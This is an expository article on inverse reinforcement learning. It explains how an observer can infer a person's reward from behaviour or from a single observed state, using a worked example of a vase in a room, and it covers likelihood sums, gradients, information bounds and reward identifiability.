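# How much a single state reveals about the intended reward

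## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and from one state

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer specifies a score for success (the reward) and an algorithm finds behaviour that collects a lot of it. In IRL, an observer starts with the behaviour and tries to infer the reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) for an observer who either knows how an agent would act in every situation or has a set of recordings of its behaviour. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked how much an observer can infer from one look at a place where somebody has been acting, without any recording of what they did.

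A person who writes a reward for a household robot remembers the task but forgets the many things the robot should leave alone. A robot rewarded only for reaching a door, for example, will knock over a vase in its way. Inferring a reward from the state of the room was intended to fill in some of these omissions.

### One room, and the terms for it

Alice wants to cross her sitting room to a door. A vase stands on the direct line, and a longer way round goes over a carpet. A *state* is a full description of the room at one moment, including where Alice is standing and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something she can do next, such as step to the left. The *dynamics* determine the next state, or its probabilities, from the current state and action. Under the dynamics here, a step into the vase breaks it and no later step mends it. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in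 every state. Following a policy for a while produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. The *reward function* scores each state, and Alice tries to make the total along her trajectory large.

Nobody can score every possible state of a real room, so most methods describe a state by a few numbers, its *features*, written φ(s). They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, r(s) = θ·φ(s), where the vector θ holds the weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as their example. The features might record whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted that they could state the weights, so they wanted to learn them from a driver.

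Three features describe Alice's room: the number of broken vases, whether she is on the carpet (1 or 0), and whether she is at the door (1 or 0). Suppose θ = (−1, 0, 1), meaning she dislikes broken vases, likes being at the door and does not care about carpets. When she is at the door, φ = (0, 0, 1) and her reward is 1 if the vase is whole, but φ = (1, 0, 1) and her reward is 0 if it is broken. Over six steps, the rewards for her two routes add up as follows.

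| Route | Steps with a broken vase | Steps on the carpet | Steps at the door | Total if θ = (−1, 0, 1) | Total if θ = (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 6 | 0 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| Round by the carpet | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Alice does better by going round if she minds about the vase and by going through if she doesn't, so an observer who sees her route learns something about the vase weight. The observer also learns something about the carpet weight, because only the longer route crosses the carpet. With a carpet weight above 1, Alice would go round even if she didn't care about the vase.

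### Why the observer needs a model of mistakes

An IRL method takes as input an environment's states, actions and dynamics, a record of behaviour, and usually a list of features. It returns a θ that would explain the behaviour, or a probability for each candidate θ. Inferring θ from behaviour requires an assumption about how rewards influence people's choices.

The obvious assumption, that people choose perfectly, works badly when they make mistakes. In the example, let −w be the weight on broken vases, and suppose the observer already knows that the other two weights are 0 and 1. Going round then beats going through whenever w is greater than ⅓, so if Alice goes round, the observer learns only that w is at least ⅓. If she stumbles into the vase one morning, the observer has to conclude that w is also at most ⅓, and therefore exactly ⅓, which is absurdly precise for two observations. Real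 records contain many such mistakes.

The usual replacement is *Boltzmann rationality*: people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in the form

P(choice) = exp(β · value of the choice) / sum of exp(β · value) over all the options,

where β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 Alice picks at random, and as β grows she approaches perfection. With β = 1 and θ = (−1, 0, 1), her two routes are worth 3 and −1, and she goes round about 98% of the time. If she is indifferent to the vase, the figures are 3 and 5, and she goes round about 12% of the time. In a longer sequence of decisions the rule applies at every step, and the value of an action is the total reward Alice can expect after taking it.

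The observer can now infer the strength of Alice's preference from how often she makes mistakes. If she goes round on 98% of her crossings, w is about 1; if she goes round on 73% of them, w is about ½. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for people who are still learning what they like. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, no method can be sure of recovering more than which action is best. If the learner settles into Boltzmann-rational choice with a known β, the observer can also recover how much better that action is by counting how often each action occurs.

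Jeon and colleagues also justify the formula as the maximum-entropy distribution for a person whose choices fall short of the best by a given amount on average, which means it assumes as little as possible beyond that average. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), inference that assumes perfect choice is not robust to any error in that assumption, while inference with the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of error. The Boltzmann model remains standard for learning a reward from people's comparisons of AI outputs, usually with β held fixed, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes.

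Boltzmann rationality models only random error, but people also err systematically. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes a simulated person who sees only a few steps ahead and so walks to a nearby reward, unaware of another further off. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, which need not be true. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out a deeper difficulty, which is that without some restriction on the errors people make, we cannot tell from behaviour whether a person pursues her preferences or reliably acts against them. An unbroken vase is equally consistent with an Alice who treasures it and an Alice who longs to smash it but always does the opposite of what she wants. Every inference below assumes that Alice does not reliably act against her preferences.

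### From many trips to one state

Records of behaviour vary widely in size. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, a Google Maps project that fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips. Each trip is a *demonstration*, a trajectory in which the observer can see both the situation and the choice. At each junction, the observer sees which road the driver took and which roads the driver passed up.

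A demonstration without its actions is a sequence of states, as in a video. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for this case, which comes up because actions are often hard to record. A robot can log the torques in its own joints while a person moves its arm by hand, but a film of a person doing the same job contains no torques. Leaving out the actions often loses little, since two consecutive states usually narrow down the action between them, and Abbeel and Ng's method needed only state sequences. It can even help, because a slow robot can learn from recordings of a fast one whose actions it could never copy.

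The record can be reduced further, to a summary of the trajectory. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, imagine an observer who knows only how long a commuter's journey took and wants to know what scenery the commuter likes. They consider every path the commuter might have taken, weight each by its probability under a candidate reward, and assess how well that reward explains the summary. In a small grid world, this method recovered the reward's parameters with good accuracy.

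Shah and colleagues place their own problem in this family, with the last state of the trajectory as the summary. The person started in some earlier state and acted for T steps (the *horizon*), and the observer sees only the final state, called the *observed state* s_0. This leaves out everything that showed a choice (the starting point, the options along the way and the time taken), so it isn't obvious that the observed state contains anything useful.

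### A place already arranged to somebody's liking

A single state of a room reveals something about people's preferences because people have already acted on them there. By the time a robot arrives, the room is already partly as they want it.

If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she had not cared about it, she would probably have knocked it over at some point while taking the short way to the door. The vase is intact, so she probably cares about it. The strength of this inference depends on how many chances she had to break it. An intact vase in a corner she never visits would be much weaker evidence that she cares.

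*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives a second example. A visitor who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards immediately starts moving carefully. The visitor has probably never been in this situation before, and evolution is unlikely to have prepared anyone for it. The visitor can infer the owner's wishes from the effort involved, because someone must have built the house of cards, and nobody would go to that trouble without caring about the result.

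The intact vase is evidence about Alice's reward because it could easily have been broken, and the standing house of cards is evidence because it was hard to build. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains both cases with one rule. A condition that takes effort to create or maintain would be missing under most rewards Alice might have had, so finding it rules out many of them. Dust on the vase, like any condition that arises by itself, would be there under nearly all of those rewards and so rules out almost none.

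By the same rule, whether an object is informative depends on the dynamics around it. In the room with the vase, walking on the carpet leaves no mark, so the carpet would look the same whatever Alice's preferences about carpets. Jeon and colleagues describe a carpet that is pristine although it lies on a possible route to a goal. Walking on this carpet would have marked it, so its condition is good evidence that people have been walking around it.

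A state reflects what people wanted enough to act on, given everything else they had to do, and this limits the inference in two ways. First, people want oxygen in the air, but Shah and colleagues observe that it is there in spite of human activity, so inferring preferences from what people brought about will miss this one. Second, as Shah and Krasheninnikov concede, a reward inferred from Alice's messy room will not favour tidiness, though she might be delighted to have a robot tidy up.

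### Goal pictures and accidental snapshots

An older way to specify a task with a single state, which is easy to confuse with this one, is to show a robot a picture of the finished job. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes one such method, in which a neural network turns the current video frame and a goal frame into feature vectors, and the reward is the distance between them. This design is sensible because the person chose the goal frame to show what success looks like.

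Jeon and colleagues distinguish information that people communicate on purpose from information that they leak. The state of a room, s_0, is leaked information, as is a pair of shoes lined up at the entrance, because nobody picked it. Some of what is in the room reflects a preference and some is accident. One of the test rooms used by Shah and colleagues contains a toy train running round a track, which is observed at one particular spot. An observer who treats s_0 as a picture of the goal will conclude that the train belongs exactly there. The state may also include an unfinished job, such as two apples in a basket that Alice meant to fill.

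So copying the observed state is the right response when that state was chosen to show the goal, but it is risky otherwise. It still works sometimes, as the AverageFeatures baseline, which rewards resemblance to the observed features and ignores the past, is competitive on some tasks.

### Three questions in one

"How much does a single state reveal?" runs together three questions with different answers.

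If two rewards would have led Alice to leave the room in the same condition, we can't tell them apart by looking at the room. How much a state reveals also depends on what counts as a state. Lindner and Shah note that in MuJoCo, a physics simulator they used for experiments with simulated animals, a state includes the velocities of the joints as well as their positions. One state of a running animal therefore shows something of how it is moving, which a photograph would not.

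An observer needs prior knowledge to infer a reward from a single state. The visitor recognises the house of cards as somebody's work only because the visitor knows how cards behave when left alone. Shah and colleagues gave their algorithm the complete dynamics and a hand-written list of features, and they say it could not have worked from s_0 alone without them. It also needed a horizon and some belief about where Alice started. When such a method succeeds, it does so partly because of this knowledge, and working out how much the knowledge contributed takes some care.

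A recovered reward can produce the right behaviour without being the true reward. Abbeel and Ng proved that a learner who matches an expert's expected feature totals will do about as well as the expert, even if the expert's weights stay unknown. A recovered reward can also describe Alice's preferences fairly well and still be of little use. A reward inferred from s_0 will tend to rate s_0 as highly as any state, so a robot that starts there and is free to do nothing will probably do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore tested their inferred reward by adding it to a deliberately incomplete instruction, such as "go to the purple door", and checking whether the vase was still standing afterwards.

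## How one state counts as evidence about a reward

A state is evidence about Alice's reward if some rewards would have made her more likely than others to leave the room that way. Shah and Krasheninnikov start from a crude procedure that no computer could finish: go through every possible reward, simulate what Alice would have done under it, and keep the rewards whose simulations can end in the observed state. Keeping or discarding is too blunt, because an Alice who cares nothing for the vase might still miss it by luck. The refined version gives each candidate θ a *likelihood*, p(s_0 | θ), which is the probability that an Alice with those weights leaves the room in state s_0. Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the *prior* p(θ), the observer's belief before looking:

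p(θ | s_0) ∝ p(s_0 | θ) · p(θ)

The left side is the *posterior*, the observer's belief after seeing the state, and ∝ means "proportional to". When an observer compares two rewards, the evidence in the state is the ratio of their likelihoods. Jeon and colleagues combine the state with other evidence, such as a correction or an instruction from Alice, by multiplying the likelihoods. This assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is fixed.

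### Adding up the pasts

Number the steps so that the observed state falls at time 0 and Alice began at time −T. Her trajectory τ is then s_{−T}, a_{−T}, …, s_{−1}, a_{−1}, s_0. Its probability is a product:

p(τ | θ) = p(s_{−T}) · ∏ π_t(a_t | s_t, θ) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), with t running from −T to −1.

Here p(s_{−T}) is the observer's belief about the state when Alice started, π_t(a_t | s_t, θ) is the probability that an Alice with weights θ takes action a_t in state s_t at time t, and P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) is the dynamics. Only π_t depends on θ, so everything the observer learns about the reward comes through Alice's actions, none of which the observer has seen.

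Shah and colleagues deal with this by adding up the probabilities of all the trajectories that end in the observed state:

p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every possible s_{−T}, a_{−T}, …, s_{−1}, a_{−1}.

This is the sum over trajectories that Kangasrääsiö and Kaski use for summaries, except that it counts trajectories ending in s_0 in full and leaves out the rest.

Nobody can add the terms up one by one. With four actions per step, a known starting point and no randomness in the dynamics, there are already about 1.1 trillion histories of twenty steps. But the sum can be organised by time. If p(s_t) is the probability of being in each state at time t, then

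p(s_{t+1}) = Σ p(s_t) · π_t(a_t | s_t, θ) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), summed over s_t and a_t,

and T repetitions of this step lead from the starting belief to p(s_0 | θ). The work grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially. It still requires a list of every state, so the exact calculation is confined to small worlds.

The formula assumes that Alice has finished. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent observed partway to an unknown goal, and so sums over possible futures as well as possible pasts. It also divides each path's contribution by the path's length, since a snapshot taken at a random moment is less likely to catch any particular point of a long journey. An earlier method estimated such a sum by simulating whole journeys and discarding those that missed the observed state, which took more than 300,000 simulated paths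 per goal in a seven-by-seven grid. Chandra and colleagues got comparable results with ten paths by starting at the observed state and sampling backwards.

Jeon and colleagues instead treat Alice as picking the final state directly from all possible states. The probability of a state is then proportional to the exponential of the average reward along the trajectories that end in it. Moving the sum inside the exponential changes what counts as evidence. Alice could now have picked a state with a broken vase, so an intact vase favours the hypothesis that she cares about vases, even if it stands in a corner she had no reason to visit, as long as some trajectory could have reached the vase. Summing over pasts gives a more sensible answer in this case, because the trajectories that reach the corner are improbable whether or not she cares about vases.

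### From a reward to a policy

The likelihood needs π_t, the behaviour to expect from an Alice with weights θ. Shah and colleagues take it from maximum causal entropy IRL, a standard method for full demonstrations, which applies Boltzmann rationality at every step. It works backwards from the end. Alice collects nothing after time 0, so V_1(s) = 0 for every state, and for each earlier time

Q_t(s, a) = θ·φ(s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′), summed over next states s′,

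V_t(s) = ln Σ exp Q_t(s, a), summed over actions a,

π_t(a | s, θ) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)).

Q_t(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, which is the reward for being in s now plus the average value of the next state. V_t(s) is the value of being in s before choosing an action. A perfect planner would set it equal to the best Q. Here it is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a *soft* maximum that is slightly above the best Q when one action is clearly superior and further above it when several are close. Two actions worth 3 and −1 give V ≈ 3.02, and two actions worth 3 each give V ≈ 3.69. The last line is the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, since subtracting V_t makes the probabilities add up to one. The size of the weights now plays the role of β, so doubling every weight makes Alice more consistent in her choices.

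The method gets its name from a second derivation, which finds the most random behaviour whose feature totals match given values on average. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, solving this problem is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations.

### Improving a guess about θ

To find the θ that makes s_0 most probable, Shah and colleagues start from a guess and repeatedly move it in the direction that raises ln p(s_0 | θ) fastest. That direction is the *gradient*, written ∇, which lists how quickly the quantity changes as each weight changes. For a single observed state it is

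∇ ln p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(past | s_0, θ) · ∇ ln p(τ | θ), summed over possible pasts.

A *past* is everything in τ before s_0. The factor ∇ ln p(τ | θ) is the gradient that ordinary IRL would use if the observer had watched τ. The observer averages this gradient over every past that could have led to s_0, weighting each past by its probability given s_0 and the current guess of θ.

The gradient of ln p(s_0 | θ) is the gradient of p(s_0 | θ) divided by p(s_0 | θ). Since p(s_0 | θ) is the sum of p(τ | θ) over trajectories τ ending in s_0, its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Each of these equals p(τ | θ) times the gradient of ln p(τ | θ). Dividing p(τ | θ) by p(s_0 | θ) gives the probability of τ given s_0.

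For one trajectory, the exact gradient is

∇ ln p(τ | θ) = Σ [φ(s_t) + E F_{t+1}(s′) − F_t(s_t)], summed over t from −T to −1.

F_t(s) stands for the feature totals Alice can expect to collect from time t to time 0 if she starts in s and follows her policy. E is the average over the next states s′ that her action might produce. The first two terms together give the expected totals after she chooses her action, and the last term gives the expected totals before she chooses. The bracket therefore measures how far her choice raised or lowered each feature's expected total compared with what the current θ predicts.

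Alice's two routes from the earlier table illustrate the gradient. Suppose the current guess is θ = 0, so she would take each route half the time. Her expected feature totals are the average of the two routes: 3 steps with a broken vase, 1 on the carpet and 4 at the door. If the observer finds Alice at the door and the vase intact, the only possible past is the longer route, with totals of 0, 2 and 3. Subtracting the expected totals gives a gradient of (−3, 1, −1), so the new guess is that Alice dislikes broken vases, mildly likes carpets and mildly dislikes the door. The first change is right, but the other two are side effects, because the observer can't tell from one possible past which of its features she was after. If a cloth covered the place where the vase stands, both routes would be possible pasts with equal weight. Their gradients, (−3, 1, −1) and (3, −1, 1), would cancel, and the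 observer would learn nothing.

Because the formula averages over s′, the inference doesn't credit Alice with outcomes she didn't choose. The commonly used gradient does, because it counts the features of the states she actually reached. Lucky and unlucky outcomes cancel over many demonstrations, but they can't when the observer has only one state, so Shah and colleagues derived an exact gradient. Approximate gradients can also do harm with full demonstrations. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) examined an older, related method. They found that the published algorithms computed its gradients only approximately when the dynamics were random, and they learned better rewards with exact gradients.

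Averaging over all pasts is as manageable as computing the likelihood. One backward pass through time computes V, Q and F for every state, and one forward pass accumulates the state probabilities and the weighted gradients. Both passes must be repeated after every update to θ, because a new θ changes which pasts are probable. Shah and colleagues named the algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). When there are too many states to list, Lindner and Shah replace the full average with sampled pasts generated by neural networks.

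### The vase in numbers

In this example with invented numbers, Alice crosses the room T times, starting with an intact vase. On each trip, she breaks it with probability 0.5 if she is indifferent to it and 0.05 if she cares about it. A broken vase stays broken. In Boltzmann terms, the two routes have equal value for the indifferent Alice, and the safe route is worth about 2.9 more (the logarithm of 0.95/0.05) for the caring Alice. The example keeps the probabilities constant, although a full RLSP calculation would make the caring Alice most careful on the early trips, since a vase broken then would be broken for longest.

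After two trips, a broken vase has two possible pasts, since it may have broken on the first trip or on the second. For the caring Alice these have probabilities 0.05 and 0.95 × 0.05, which add up to 0.0975. An intact vase has only one past, two safe trips, with probability 0.95² = 0.9025. In general

p(intact | caring) / p(intact | indifferent) = 0.95^T / 0.5^T = 1.9^T.

After one trip, an intact vase is weak evidence that Alice cares about it, with a likelihood ratio of 1.9 to 1. After ten trips, the ratio is about 613 to 1. If no trip passes the vase, Alice can't break it whether or not she cares about it, so both likelihoods are 1 and the ratio stays at 1 however long she lives there.

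The observer doesn't need to know that the vase was whole at the start. A vase that is intact now must have been intact all along, so if it started whole with probability q, whatever Alice's motive, q multiplies both likelihoods and cancels. Uncertainty about her route matters far more. If there is a 10% chance that none of her ten trips went near the vase, the likelihood ratio falls from 613 to about 6, because an indifferent Alice is much more likely to have left the vase intact by never going near it than by missing it ten times in a row. A single state therefore supports a very strong conclusion only if the observer is nearly certain what the person had the opportunity to do.

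The compounding in 1.9^T also helps to explain a conclusion of Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, that a final state is particularly useful for showing what should be left alone. The longer a fragile object has stayed intact, the stronger the evidence that it should be left alone. For finished work, a longer history can weaken the evidence that Alice values it. Two apples in a basket suggest some enthusiasm for apples if she has had ten steps to pick them but very little if she has had a hundred, so an observer who assumes the wrong T will misjudge her interest in apples.

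### One best guess, or all the plausible ones

Comparing two fixed motives does not show how much Alice cares about the vase. Let w be how much more she values the safe route than the other, so that she breaks the vase on a given trip with probability 1/(1 + e^w). After T trips with the vase intact, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to w is T/(1 + e^w). This shrinks as w grows but stays positive, so the likelihood has no maximum, and an observer who tries to maximise it will conclude that Alice cares infinitely.

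A prior prevents this by making extreme weights improbable. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, or bell curve. If its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, the most probable w is about 0.40 after one trip and 1.63 after ten. At 1.63, Alice would still break the vase on 16% of her trips. This estimate of w is moderate as much because of the choice of prior as because of the intact vase, and a wider curve would give a larger w.

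Alternatively, Shah and colleagues describe how to keep the whole posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to write down. The algorithm starts from a random θ and proposes a nearby θ′. It computes Alice's policy under θ′ and uses it to calculate p(s_0 | θ′) · p(θ′). If this product is higher than the one for θ, the algorithm moves to θ′. If it is lower, the algorithm moves with probability equal to the new product divided by the old one. Over a long run, the θs it visits form a sample from the posterior. In early trials this was slower and noisier than following the gradient, and Shah and colleagues did not take it further.

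By using a single best guess, they lost the distinction between two reasons a weight can be near zero. An observer may put the vase weight near zero because Alice broke vases about as often as an indifferent person would, or because she never went near one and the estimate stayed at its prior value. A robot can safely ignore vases only in the first case. The posterior would be narrow in that case and wide in the second, and Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could use this difference to decide when to act cautiously or ask Alice.

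Kangasrääsiö and Kaski consider the full posterior particularly important when the data are only a summary. Besides the exact sum, they offer an estimate made by simulating many trajectories under each candidate θ and counting the share that reproduce the observation. For a single state, the observer counts how often a simulated Alice ends in exactly s_0, which may never happen in a large world. To handle this, they suggest either adding a small constant to the estimate or accepting simulations that come close to the observation. The second option requires the observer to decide which differences between states matter.

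### Measuring the evidence in bits

The ratio of 613 to 1 applies to an observer who has already found the vase intact. To measure how much the vase's state reveals in general, we average over what the observer might find. The usual measure is *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. Uncertainty here means *entropy*, H = −Σ p · log₂ p, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin certain to land heads has an entropy of 0.

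Researchers already use mutual information to decide which demonstrations to request. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) justifies this choice on the grounds that maximising the mutual information between the demonstrations and the reward is equivalent to maximising the average log-probability that the observer ends up assigning to the true reward. Mutual information counts all knowledge of the reward equally, whether or not anybody can use it. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an observer who maximises mutual information may request demonstrations to learn exactly how bad a state is, even when the robot already knows to avoid it.

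Suppose that before looking, the observer thinks the two motives equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After one trip, the vase is intact with probability 0.725, the average of 0.95 and 0.5. Finding it intact raises the probability that Alice cares to 66% and leaves 0.93 bits of uncertainty. Finding it broken, which has probability 0.275, lowers the probability that she cares to 9% and leaves 0.44 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.795 bits, so the state of the vase provides about 0.20 bits of information about Alice's motive. The table gives the same calculation for longer histories, and its last column shows how much the observer would learn from a log recording which trip broke the vase, if any did.

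| Trips (T) | Chance the vase is intact | Intact favours caring by | Broken favours indifference by | Bits from the state | Bits from the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 1.9 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| 5 | 40% | 25 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 | 0.486 | 0.532 |
| 10 | 30% | 613 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 0.390 | 0.566 |
| 50 | 3.8% | 87 trillion to 1 | 1.08 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.567 |

The state becomes more informative over the first five trips and less informative after that. Early on, each trip makes the two Alices' rooms more likely to differ. Later, the information falls because even a careful person eventually breaks a vase. After fifty trips, an intact vase would show which motive Alice had, but the observer will almost certainly find a broken one, which is nearly as likely under one motive as under the other. A single state is therefore most informative once a person's preferences have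 had time to affect it, but before accidents hide their effect.

### Two ceilings

Mutual information is symmetric, so the state reveals as much about the reward as the reward reveals about the state. A state therefore can't carry more information about the reward than its own entropy. After fifty trips, the observer is so confident that the vase will be broken that the vase's state has an entropy of only 0.24 bits, and no analysis of that state could extract more than 0.24 bits about the reward.

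This ceiling becomes severe when the observer has many rewards to tell apart. A room with thirty places where Alice might stand and one vase that is whole or broken has sixty possible states, so the state's entropy is at most 5.9 bits. If each of three reward weights can take ten values, there are a thousand candidate rewards, and identifying one takes about 10 bits. An observer who names one reward for each possible state can name at most sixty of the thousand, and so will be right at most 6% of the time if all are equally likely beforehand. More detail in the state raises the ceiling but may not add any information about Alice. For example, a toy train that stops at a random point on its track adds entropy unrelated to her preferences.

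On average, a final state also can't reveal more about the reward than the whole trajectory does. The reward influences the state only through what Alice did, and the state is the last part of the trajectory. By a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*, discarding or rearranging data can't add information about their source.

The last two columns of the table are equal after one trip, because the state then shows everything the log records. After fifty trips, the log still carries 0.567 bits and the state only 0.040. Most of the information from the fifty trips is in *when* the vase broke, since a break on the first trip suggests indifference, while one on the thirtieth suggests that a careful person had an accident. An observer could recover some of this information if the state preserved the timing, for instance if dust had gathered on the broken pieces.

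In other cases the information is entirely in the sequence. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, compare a person who chooses by a fixed Boltzmann rule with one who is still learning which of two actions brings an apple and which a banana. If the outcome is pure chance, the fixed chooser's behaviour reveals nothing about which fruit they like. But the learner tends to repeat an action that brought the preferred fruit and to switch after the other, so two rounds together reveal the preference. Neither round alone would reveal it, nor would a final state that recorded only the last round.

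Even complete trajectories give limited information about a reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for a reward with d weights and a large number n of full expert trajectories, no method can guarantee a squared error that shrinks faster than in proportion to d/n. Halving the typical error in the weights therefore takes about four times as many trajectories, and a single state contains at most as much information as one trajectory. Some rewards cannot be told apart even with unlimited data, because they lead to the same choices in every situation.

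## What one state leaves undetermined

An observer who sees only Alice's room can't tell apart rewards whose effects left no trace there. More data can help distinguish those rewards, but not rewards that lead to the same choices everywhere.

### Different rewards, same choices

The standard way to change a reward without changing behaviour is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its *potential*, and replace the reward for taking action a in state s with

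r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)].

As before, E averages over the possible next states s′. The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Most of the theorems below concern people who never stop acting, and discounting keeps their total reward finite.

The new reward adds the potential of the state Alice is in and subtracts the potential of the state she enters. The potential subtracted at one step is added back at the next, so these terms cancel along her trajectory. Only the potential of her starting state remains, and she can't choose that state.

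Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof for Boltzmann-rational choice. Alice's values satisfy Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)], with V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a). Try Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s) as her values under the new reward. Adding the same number to every Q in a state adds that number to V, so Ṽ(s) = V(s) + Φ(s), and

r̃(s, a) + γ · E[Ṽ(s′)] = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)] + γ · E[V(s′)] + γ · E[Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) + Φ(s).

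The guess therefore solves the new equation, which has only one solution because γ is below 1. Her policy is exp(Q̃ − Ṽ) = exp(Q − V), the same as before.

Suppose Alice moves between a hall and a study, and at each step she can stay or cross. Her true reward is 1 in the study and 0 in the hall, and γ is ½. Setting Φ(hall) = 0 and Φ(study) = 2 gives the following.

| Situation and action | True reward | Shaped reward | True Q | Shaped Q | Probability under both |
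|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the hall, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 38% |
| In the hall, cross | 0 | −1 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 62% |
| In the study, stay | 1 | 2 | 2.47 | 4.47 | 62% |
| In the study, cross | 1 | 3 | 1.97 | 3.97 | 38% |

The shaped reward penalizes Alice for entering the study and gives her more reward for leaving it than for staying. It looks like the reward of someone who dislikes the study, but no amount of watching Alice would distinguish it from the true reward.

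According to Kang, the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is also the only ambiguity here, meaning that two rewards on states and actions produce the same Boltzmann policy only if they differ by a potential. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. A policy supplies only n(k − 1), since the probabilities in each state add up to one, and the n missing numbers are the potentials.

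### Rewards that depend only on the state

The shaped reward in the table depends on Alice's action as well as on the room she is in, so an observer who knows that her reward depends only on the room can rule out the shaped reward. When the reward depends only on the room, the logarithm of the odds that she is next in the study is γ times the difference between the two rooms' rewards. Odds of 62 to 38 have a logarithm of 0.5, so the study must be worth 1 more than the hall. The observer still doesn't know only whether a constant has been added to both rooms' rewards, which would not affect Alice's choices.

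This doesn't work in every environment. Cao and colleagues prove an exact condition for deterministic dynamics. Two states are *linked* if Alice can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of linked states connects them. Behaviour fixes a reward on states up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked.

The condition fails for a piece that must move one square horizontally or vertically on a chessboard every turn, because each move takes it to a square of the other colour. Adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1/γ from every white one leaves the piece's choices unchanged, since after discounting, the penalty on each white square cancels the bonus on the black square before it. Letting the piece stand still on just one square would link the two colours and remove the ambiguity. In Alice's room, the square beside the vase links states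 where the vase is intact to states where it is broken, because from there she can step past the vase or into it. If she can also stand still, a complete record of her policy would be enough to determine how much she minds a broken vase.

When outcomes are random, links alone are not enough. Suppose one action always leads to a room with one apple, while another leads with equal probability to a room with none or a room with two. A potential equal to the number of apples averages 1 under both actions, so the choice between them can't reveal whether the reward contains that potential. Cao and colleagues show that the link condition is again exact if each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states. Kang notes that actions with different odds are not sufficient, as the apple example shows.

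Other information can replace the assumption that the reward depends only on states. Cao and colleagues prove that even a reward on states and actions is determined up to a constant if an observer sees it at work under two sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors. If the two environments are very similar, the calculation is sensitive to small errors in the estimated policies. A deadline can also help to separate what Alice wants now from what she is working towards, because the future matters less to her as the deadline approaches. If she acts for T steps and the value of the final state is known, an unchanging reward is determined up to a constant, provided that she could be in any state at a common time and has enough different ways to divide her time among the states. If the reward may change from step to step, one number for every state at every step is again left undetermined.

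When the reward is built from a fixed list of features, only certain combinations of their weights are ambiguous. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies these combinations using a matrix that records how quickly each expected feature total changes as each weight changes. Two weight vectors produce the same trajectories exactly when multiplying this matrix by their difference gives zero. For example, if the features are "in the hall" and "in the study", raising both weights equally changes nothing, because Alice is always in one or the other. The ambiguous combinations don't depend on her true weights, so an observer can work them out from the dynamics and features before seeing any behaviour.

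### Ranking kinds of data

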